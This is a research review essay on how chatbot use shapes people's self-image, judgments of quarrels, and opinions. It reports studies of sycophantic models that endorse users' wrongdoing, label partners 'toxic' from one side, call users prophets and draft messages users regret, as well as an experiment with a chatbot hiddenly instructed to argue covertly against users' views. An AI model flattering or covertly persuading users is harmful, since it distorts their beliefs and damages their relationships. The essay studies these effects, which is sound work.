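The existing data could help separate the two explanations. Some participants probably rated themselves above the AI on a positive trait before the chat. If they lowered that rating after it, they moved towards the AI and away from a flattering self-image. High ratings often drop a little anyway when people rate themselves again, so the researchers would have to compare the drop with the one in the impersonal group.

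A new experiment could give a chatbot a reserved or gloomy personality and test whether users become gloomier. This is feasible because Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, have already had 1,000 people talk to versions of GPT-5 instructed to be extroverted or introverted. They measured trust and opinions but not how participants saw themselves.

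### How often AI takes the user's side

The experiments on how people judge others are larger, and researchers have a clearer idea of the cause. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the poster. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these posts, and affirmed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

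Their best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this seems to be a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely". On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A 49% increase on 39% would be only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was zero, so the difference can't be a percentage increase.

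The models sided with users more heavily than the headline suggests, but they took sides less often. The rates count only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, fewer than a third. Someone who asks one of these models for advice will often get no verdict, but when they do get one, it will nearly always be in their favour.

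Another weakness of the Reddit result is that every poster in the sample had lost the vote, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of them. A better test describes the same quarrel from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains how a benchmark called ELEPHANT does this. The benchmark counts a model as morally sycophantic if it finds each person not at fault when that person tells the story.

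One reply that Cheng and colleagues collected shows how a model can take sides without appearing to. According to Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money.

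The reply describes a two-year lie as "unconventional" and gives a respectable motive for it, without stating that the user was right. It refers to the girlfriend only indirectly, through the phrase "the relationship". She may have paid more than her share of the rent or worried about the user's future, but the reply includes no questions about either. A user who felt guilty enough to ask now has an explanation that sounds like a counsellor's.

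### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 American adults, aged 38 on average. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot in a live chat of eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do. For the rest, it disapproved.

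After the live chat, people who had used the endorsing chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25% (averages of roughly 5.2 and 4.2, inferred from the published figures). They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Judging by the published margins of error, these effects are around 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the second is about as small as the opinion shift in the first co-writing experiment.

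The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, perhaps because people have no memories of an imagined quarrel to weigh against the reply. Belief in being right rose by 1.5 to 2 points, and willingness to make peace fell by 1 to 1.5 points. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

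The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Similarly, the boy's essay left out the victim's mother because his assistant never mentioned her.

Cheng and colleagues tried two changes that might have protected people from the replies' influence. In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, some people read a warm, chatty reply and others a machine-like one. In the other, half were told that a human had written the reply and half that an AI had. Neither change significantly altered the replies' effect on people's judgments, although people trusted the advice less if they thought it came from an AI. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

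Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Some called the endorsing chatbot "fair" or "honest". Eder and colleagues found the same preference for agreement in conversations about contested topics such as space exploration. Their participants found an AI more trustworthy and competent when it shared their opinion, but sharing their personality made little or no difference. Training a chatbot on users' approval therefore rewards it for agreeing with them.

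The experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed with one that disapproved, and had no neutral chatbot. The one-point gap after the live chat could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. This makes it hard to keep chatbots neutral, because a girl who asks whether her friend wronged her may take a careful non-answer as a yes.

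Nobody knew who was in the right in the real quarrels. Some of the 800 people had presumably been wronged, and the chatbot was right to take their side. For them, apologizing to someone who had bullied them would not have been progress. The imagined quarrels had at least been judged by strangers, though those judgments reflect the habits of one Reddit community.

### Whether a friend would do any better

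In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Peking University researcher Shaoshuai Meng objected that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they are also likely to flatter. He added that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the letter at length.

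In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the quarrel because many users think of AI as neutral, and they got similar results from Reddit voters and paid online workers. They left open whether people close to the user would agree with the user more or less than the models do.

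The girl's best friend might well have told her the same thing as the chatbot, but the girl would know that her friend was on her side and could discount her opinion. Participants who thought the chatbot was impartial had no reason to do that. A friend may also know the other girl and remember that she once told a secret to get somebody help. Meng's objection therefore weakens the claim that AI is unusually flattering, but not the finding that its endorsement changes people's minds.

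The test of warm and machine-like replies partly answers his worry about empathy, because it separated warmth from approval by including warm replies that disapproved of the user's behaviour. A company could train a chatbot to comfort the girl and also to ask her what her friend might say.

### From advice to action

A judgment about a friend matters more if the person acts on it, for example by sending a message or ending the friendship. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6%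 of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

But 59.5% of the control group said the same, and the chatbot had given them advice too, though presumably about things like photography or gardening. The 16-point gap is therefore the fairer measure of how much more readily people acted on personal advice. The answers are also self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. A woman who talked to her manager after the chatbot suggested it might have been about to do so anyway. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests they weren't just carrying out their own plans.

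People weren't much more careful when more was at stake. Of those who described the most severe problems, 62% still followed the advice, and people were about as likely to take a step that was hard to reverse as a trivial one. Giving the chatbot a participant's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months has far more of these details, so the effect could be larger outside the trial.

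Overall sycophancy didn't predict who followed the advice. One component of it, flattery, did predict this, but the researchers hadn't planned to analyze the components separately, and people who draw out flattery may be more likely to follow advice anyway.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. On average they came to no harm, though a filter blocked the chatbot's worst replies. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

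Luettgau and colleagues measured people's moods and symptoms, not how they saw themselves or the people they had discussed. If Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is right, acting on advice could change both. A man who stops calling his brother because a chatbot recommended distance may conclude from his own silence that he never liked his brother much.

### What people tell Claude

Chat logs show what people bring up when no experimenter chooses the topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team partly from Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. The team looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort a user's picture of reality, those in which users left moral judgments to Claude, and those in which users let it make their personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind made up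 fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though, about 8% were moderate or severe cases.

The potential distortions of reality were most often about what other people think and feel. In some long conversations about relationships, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and told the user to leave. Other distortions were about the user's own identity, as when Claude told some users that they were prophets or chosen ones, and those users built more elaborate beliefs on each confirmation.

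These counts mostly measure the potential for harm, because a log seldom shows what a user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted in ways they regretted in 0.018%. Several of the users with regrets had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives, and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret sending a message don't report it to the chatbot.

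The 8% also depends on Sharma and colleagues' moral view that people have to discover their own values. Claude therefore gets the best score when it offers several perspectives and imposes none. Suppose the boy whose friends mock a classmate kept asking Claude whether each new picture was all right, and Claude kept saying no. Under their scheme, that could count as a risk to his judgment, but people who want AI to teach values would call it good advice.

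In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average when users had done something they regretted, but above average when they had taken on a false belief. Someone who sends a message that goes wrong soon gets an angry reply, but they can believe something false about a friend for years without being corrected.

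Such conversations became more common during 2025 among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people had started to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. For example, it counted Claude as sycophantic for agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only the user's side. When people pushed back, the rate was 18%, twice as high as when they didn't.

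These rates are much lower than the ones Cheng and colleagues found, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Cheng and colleagues counted approval, deserved or not, as a share of clear verdicts. Anthropic counted excessive agreement as a share of all conversations, and used one Claude model to grade the others. Neither figure measures how many users changed their minds. Anthropic says transcripts can't show that, or whom people would have asked instead.

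*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users that found high rates of sycophantic messages. But these logs, like the transcripts in the lawsuits, can't show how often flattery does harm.

### Whether newer models flatter less

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic trained new models on practice conversations based on the ways users push Claude toward sycophancy, such as flooding it with one-sided detail. The models then continued real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. Anthropic reports that in conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice conversations caused the drop.

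The industry seems to have improved little. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave users more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Some of that support may be deserved because people often have sensible plans, but that is unlikely to be the only reason every model leaned the same way. Each model also flattered users on average.

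Results also depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of whether models give in to users about facts, and the least on ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to users' feelings and quarrels. A parent would learn little from the factual test about whether a chatbot will flatter a child about her friends. Researchers also usually test a model through its programming interface, while the child uses an app that the company may have tuned to be warmer.

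Training a model to agree less also has a drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less when they get good information from other sources. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both deference and these revisions. A chatbot trained to agree less may therefore keep its first interpretation of the quarrel even after the girl pastes in a message that changes the story.

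### What would settle how far confiding changes people

The next experiment on self-concept should vary the AI's personality. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk about themselves with a cheerful, reserved or blunt chatbot, or with another person. If users of the reserved chatbot came to see themselves as more reserved, flattery alone couldn't explain it. Participants could describe themselves on a questionnaire before and after, and friends or relatives could fill in the same questionnaire about them. Comparing the answers would show whether the new self-image was more accurate than the old one. This matters because some changes are corrections, as when a woman stops believing she is worthless.

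Research on quarrels still lacks the other person's account. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends or housemates who had recently fallen out, excluding any pair in which one was afraid of the other. Both would write down what happened. One would then confide in an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that always asks about the other person's side, a friend, or a diary. Before and after confiding, that person would predict how the other would answer questions such as "Did you mean to hurt me?" The researchers would compare these predictions with the other person's real answers to see whether the predictions had become more or less accurate after confiding. Two weeks later, they would ask the other person whether they had received an apology.

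This would replace the chatbot that always disapproves with alternatives people actually have. It would also need a large sample. If an ordinary chatbot, compared with a diary, reduced people's willingness to make peace by half as much as in the live chats, the researchers would need about 930 quarrelling pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Pairs who agreed to take part would probably be on better terms than most people who take a quarrel to a chatbot. Anthropic proposes to interview people after Claude has given them guidance, which would reach some of those users. The interviews would reveal regrets, such as a text message that someone wishes she hadn't sent, but not that a girl still believes a false story about her friend, unless somebody also asked the friend.

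## Whether the changes last and add up

In the experiments on quarrels and on co-writing, people took the final survey minutes after they stopped using the AI. A shift that fades within days does little to shape a person's opinions. But the girl talks to her chatbot several times a week, and if part of each shift remains by the next chat, small effects could build into a settled distrust of her friends. How far they build depends on how fast each shift fades and how often the chatbot renews it. Nearly all the research on this is on adults, and most of it is about politics.

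### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of a slanted chatbot's effects in everyday use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and most other features of commercial products, and paid American registered voters, aged 47 on average, to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

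For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The chatbot was supposed to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, then add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same service without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

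Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, which should have made their views easy to change. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have moved about 1 voter in 100, and the open conversation 21 in 100. The margin of error for the hidden argument runs from −1.6 to 3.7 voters per 100, so its true effect could be zero. The effect did not appear to grow across the weekly surveys.

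UBI seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had seen the chatbot mention it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances with other political subjects, such as abortion, which came up in 0.04% of conversations, and immigration, which came up in 0.3%.

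Velez and colleagues explain the weak result by dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most people received this one rarely or never, and a passing remark did little to persuade those who received it. The sentences about UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden-argument conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of participants whose earlier chats predicted the most openings to bring up UBI had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

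That last comparison is weak evidence against accumulation, because it is between averages of 1.9 and 0.8 persuasive conversations. Across the whole group, the chatbot argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person over the eight weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company would struggle to slip a political message into ordinary chatbot use, but much weaker evidence about what happens to someone who hears the same message every week.

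It does contain a hint that the remarks' effect wore off quickly. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI in the day before the final survey, 0.06 among those who had done so in the past week, and 0.03 overall. But the researchers didn't assign these openings at random, so people who had just been discussing money may differ from the rest.

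People who received the hidden argument were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would probably lose more users. As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, it might still change opinions more than this experiment did if it trained a model to persuade instead of just instructing it.

Their result fits a wider doubt about whether persuasion in the laboratory carries over to ordinary life. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed minds more effectively than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that it may be hard to turn this ability into influence outside a study, and in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026)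 argues that there is no evidence anyone has done so. But studies usually have a comparison group and ordinary life seldom does, so a shift of a point or two could go unnoticed.

### What is left after a month

Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled the survey because the hidden argument had so little effect. So we don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted. Other researchers who resurveyed people after open persuasion usually found that less than half of the effect remained.

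The largest of these studies is a British one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Chatbots argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that averaged nine minutes. GPT-4o moved people's views by about 9 points out of 100. A month later, 36% to 42% of that effect remained, or about 3 to 4 points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test before the 2024 American presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards him, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that roughly a third of the effect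 remained a month later, which counts against the suspicion that such shifts are too short-lived to matter.

The estimate that a third of the effect lasted is less secure than it sounds. Lin and colleagues based it on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later, so the estimate also includes people who revised their answer just because they had spent six minutes thinking about the election. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups directly, the remaining effect was 26% of the original, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. They note that an effect this small is hard to detect in the smaller sample that returned for the follow-up. By either estimate, the remaining effect was around one point.

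Some changes last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory each believed. Their belief fell by about 20%, and *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that the effect lasted at least two months. This may be because a conspiracy theory often rests on particular claims, and a person who learns why one of them is false may remember the reason.

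A pilot by Velez and colleagues points the same way. Before the UBI experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot for about a week. It secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. Opinions in the first group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than in the second at the time, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when the difference could have been chance. The effect on people's beliefs about what scientists think faded more slowly, and eight weeks later those who had heard the favourable case were still less likely to say that scientists consider social media harmful. So the boy may remember a fact about wrongful convictions from his writing assistant for longer than he keeps the attitude he formed while typing it.

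A lasting belief can still change when someone corrects it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed AI to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised people's belief in them. Later corrections reversed the effect. A girl who tells nobody what her chatbot said about her friend is less likely to hear a correction.

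The study closest to the girl's situation is one of the smallest. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, aged 23 on average, to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One such act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above the midpoint and for strictness on acts rated below it. Ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later.

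Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further movement was small enough to be easily explained by chance. High and low ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people rate things again, and the chatbot pushed them in that same direction. The acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot started near the middle on average, so they are a poor check for this drift. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the experiment needs repeating with the direction of the chatbot's push chosen at random.

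AI can also change how sure people are of a view without changing the view. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, had GPT-4 reinforce people's opinions on issues such as housing and immigration, challenge them, or discuss them neutrally. Among 1,293 adults who took part in both waves, GPT-4 reduced confidence by about 4 points out of 100, and the reduction was still there 10 to 21 days later. It raised confidence much less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports no strengthening.

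This offers some reassurance that chatbots won't harden people's opinions. But the issues were prominent ones, and people who are already sure of a view have little room to become surer. The boy was unsure what he thought about the death penalty, so an assistant that agreed with his first sentence could have raised his confidence a lot. Whether lower confidence is a loss depends on the case, since it might make one student more willing to listen and leave another ready to accept whatever the next chatbot suggests.

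### How small shifts could add up

None of these follow-ups shows what happens when the persuasion is repeated, but they can be used to work out what to expect. Suppose that each weekly session shifts a view by d points, and that a fraction r of any shift survives to the next week. The shift is d after the first session and d + rd after the second. It keeps growing until the amount that fades in a week equals the amount a session adds. Just after each session, it approaches

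d / (1 − r).

Suppose d is 2 points on a 100-point scale and half of any shift disappears every four weeks. Then r is the fourth root of one half, or about 0.84, and the shift levels off near 12.6 points. It gets halfway there after four sessions and three quarters of the way after eight. If only 5% of the shift survives each week, it never gets much above 2 points. These numbers are invented, although the shift in the pilot on social media faded at about the slower of these two rates over the first three weeks.

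The same calculation shows why the UBI experiment could hardly have detected shifts adding up. People had an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, or one every six to seven weeks. If half of a shift fades every four weeks, about two thirds of the first shift would have gone before the second conversation.

The formula assumes that every session has the same effect, but an argument probably persuades less the fifth time someone hears it, and a person who has already moved has less far to go. It also assumes that every shift fades at a constant rate. Suppose that 40% of a shift remains after a month, as in the British study. If the shift fades steadily, the total effect of weekly 2-point sessions would level off at about 10 points. If instead 60% disappears within days and the rest is permanent, each session adds 0.8 points for good, and the total after a year would be over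 40. A real opinion is unlikely to move that far, but researchers can't tell the two patterns apart from a single survey after a month.

### Why political opinions may be a poor guide to self-concept

Hidden political persuasion failed mainly because Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention UBI. A support chatbot that affects how the girl sees herself and her friends doesn't have this problem, because she brings up the subject every time she opens the app and spends the whole conversation on it.

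Another difference is that the UBI chatbot argued against what people already thought, and some of them noticed, while a sycophantic chatbot agrees with the girl's first account of the quarrel. People rate that kind of reply as better advice, so they have little reason to stop using the chatbot.

Repetition may also change how much weight a user gives the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more, for instance by acting on its advice, than those who discussed political ones. This gap grew from 7 points out of 100 in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew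 from 4 points to 9, even though the emotional conversations lost their initial extra appeal. If people act on more advice as the weeks pass, d could rise with repetition instead of falling. But Kirk and colleagues measured people's relationship with the AI, and a person can rely on it for advice without coming to see herself differently.

A changed self-image could also sustain itself without more chats. If the girl decides that her friends can't be trusted, she may stop confiding in them, and they may drift away, which will seem to prove her right. An opinion about UBI doesn't change a person's surroundings in this way.

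Changes in how people see themselves might also fade, because a person's self-concept rests on years of memories, and teachers, friends and exam results keep adding to it. If a chatbot persuades a boy that he is brilliant at chemistry, a poor test result the next day may correct him. People seldom get such direct feedback on their opinions about UBI. People's ratings of their own traits shifted slightly after one chat with GPT-4o, but nobody asked them again, so the shift might have been gone by the next morning. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study in which 992 people sought advice from a chatbot daily for five days, describes the effects of sustained use on self-perception as largely unexamined.

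### What a year-long study would need to measure

A year-long study would need a comparison group. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with a chatbot every week for four weeks and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from the data how opinions would have changed without one. Fewer than a third of those who registered completed all four sessions. Velez and colleagues kept 81% of their participants to the end by paying them every week, and a longer study would have to do something similar.

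The researchers would need to vary how often people confide as well as whether they do. If each session produces a 2-point shift that fades by half every four weeks, the total shift should level off at 12.6 points with weekly sessions and at 4 points with sessions every four weeks. If part of each shift is permanent, both groups should keep moving for as long as the sessions continue. Ordinary users won't keep to a timetable, so the researchers would also need users' consent to count how often each of them discussed friends, family or their own character.

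Participants would describe themselves and their closest relationships before the study and every month during it. The timing wouldn't depend on when they last chatted with the AI, so that a passing mood would be less likely to look like a lasting change. The researchers would also record what participants did, such as whether they still saw the friends they had named at the start, because a friendship can stay broken even after the opinion that ended it has changed.

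It would be wrong to spend a year trying to make teenagers think worse of their friends, so a company could randomly give some consenting users a version of the chatbot that asks about the other person's side and leave the rest with the ordinary one. Halfway through the year, some people in each group would stop confiding in the chatbot, provided they had other support. The researchers would survey them a day, a week, a month and six months later to see how much of the difference between the groups remained.

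## Whether young or distressed people are more easily influenced

Most people in the persuasion and co-writing experiments were adults paid to talk or write. The girl at midnight is fifteen and upset, and both may make her easier to influence. Psychologists were testing versions of that idea long before chatbots existed, and the results are mixed.

### The impressionable years

According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people's political and social attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then stay fairly stable afterward. A rival hypothesis is that attitudes gradually become harder to change as people age. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, compared the two using American election surveys from 1956 to 1980, in which interviewers asked the same people the same questions several times.

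People's survey answers can change because their opinions have changed or because they answered carelessly. Repeated surveys help separate the two. Careless errors are new each time, so they weaken the match between the first and third surveys no more than the match between the first and second. Real changes accumulate, so later answers match the first survey less and less. After allowing for error, Krosnick and Alwin found that young adults had the least stable attitudes, and that stability didn't keep rising with age after young adulthood. People aged 66 to 83 answered less consistently than middle-aged people, but the difference came from random error.

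The surveys covered people old enough to vote, so this test included nobody the girl's age. Young adults might also change their opinions more because they leave home, change jobs and meet new people, and a forty-year-old who went through as much might change as much. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this objection using the Watergate scandal, and finds that young adults were more sensitive to the scandal even with exposure held constant.

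Later evidence also suggests that political views settle early. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, used long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to test whether people's politics changed after they married, had a first child, divorced, were widowed, started work, lost a job or retired. None of these events made a substantial difference. But they also made little difference to people who went through them early, so youth doesn't seem to make people responsive to every new experience.

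Older people can change their opinions too. Penny Visser and Jon Krosnick reported in 1998 that people become more open to persuasion again late in life. Support for same-sex marriage has grown in every American generation since the 1990s, including among people who were over fifty when the debate began.

### Changing more and changing for longer

A young person could be easier to influence because each conversation shifts her views further, or because the shifts last longer. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) separates these possibilities using surveys of white Americans' attitudes to the police, taken before and after an officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

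Favourability towards the police fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people aged 18 to 24, compared with 0.02 among people over 50. Young Democrats and independents still held their new view more than half a year later, and a smaller survey that followed the same people suggests the change lasted until 2024. Young Republicans were also easily influenced at first, with a fall of 0.07, but within a few weeks they had returned to roughly where they started.

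Keskintürk's explanation is that young people have fewer earlier thoughts about an issue to compete with a new one, and that their party loyalties determine which new thoughts they keep. Repetition may also matter, since young Democrats presumably kept hearing criticism of the police from people they trusted. A chatbot could provide similar repetition by bringing up the same interpretation of a friendship every night.

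When small shifts in opinion build up, the total depends on both the size of each shift and how long it lasts. Weekly shifts of 2 points that fade by half every four weeks would level off at a total of 12.6 points. For a teenager whose opinion shifted twice as much with each chat, the total would level off at about 25. It would reach nearly the same level for a second teenager who shifted by the usual 2 points but whose shifts took eight weeks to fade by half. A survey taken minutes after one chat would not detect the second teenager's greater susceptibility.

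### Friends, pressure and identity

Research on younger adolescents has mostly examined how other people influence them. In 2015, Lisa Knoll and colleagues asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, to rate the risk of everyday situations. The visitors then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of adults or teenagers, and rated each situation again. Every age group moved towards the rating they saw, and the youngest moved furthest. Only the 12- to 14-year-olds changed their ratings more when they thought the rating came from teenagers than when they thought it came from adults.

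It is hard to know whether a chatbot influences young people more as a friend would or as a textbook would. A companion chatbot that plays a classmate might influence a thirteen-year-old as a friend would, while one that sounds like a textbook might have more influence on a younger child. In Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan's 2007 study, self-reported resistance to peer influence also rose between ages 14 and 18, so a result from university students may not apply to children in their first year of secondary school.

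In research on police interviews, Richardson, Gudjonsson and Kelly found in 1995 that juvenile offenders gave in to leading questions about as often as adult offenders, but changed more of their answers after an interviewer told them they had made mistakes. This is a reason to worry about a chatbot that presses a teenager to change her mind, though a typical chatbot is more likely to agree with her.

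How easily a teenager is influenced may depend as much on what she is deciding as on her age. The psychologist Erik Erikson saw forming an identity as the main task of adolescence. James Marcia later divided that task into exploring possible values and roles and committing to some of them. A teenager can commit without exploring, such as by adopting her parents' plans for her, which Marcia called foreclosure. A chatbot could help her explore by describing lives that nobody in her town leads. It could also lead to something like foreclosure if it told her early on what kind of person she was and she stopped exploring.

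### Two chatbots and an ignored student

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran one of the few experiments on how young adolescents respond to a chatbot's manner. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project.

In one conversation, the chatbot used what the researchers call a relational style, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and was "always here to listen". In the other, it used a transparent style, saying that AI doesn't have feelings and describing what many students experience. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group. Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Most parents also chose the relational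 style for their child, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%.

On five-point scales, the adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot than to the transparent one (3.6 against 2.8) and trusted it slightly more (3.9 against 3.6). They also rated it more helpful (4.3 against 3.9), a wider gap than for trust, yet Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both chatbots about equally helpful. With this many adolescents rating both, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap in helpfulness, and the statistical adjustment for age may have obscured it. A chatbot designed to avoid emotional closeness may therefore seem less useful to the children it is meant to protect.

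The two conversations differed in content as well as warmth. The transparent chatbot suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas "unintentionally", while the relational one never mentioned the classmates' side. Some of the adolescents may have preferred the relational chatbot because it agreed with the student, as adults did in the sycophancy experiments.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported worse family relationships. But they weren't especially troubled. They scored about 51 on an anxiety scale where the average young person scores 50, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot scored about 45. So ordinary thirteen-year-olds tend to like the relational chatbot, though unusually calm ones are more likely than the rest to choose the transparent one.

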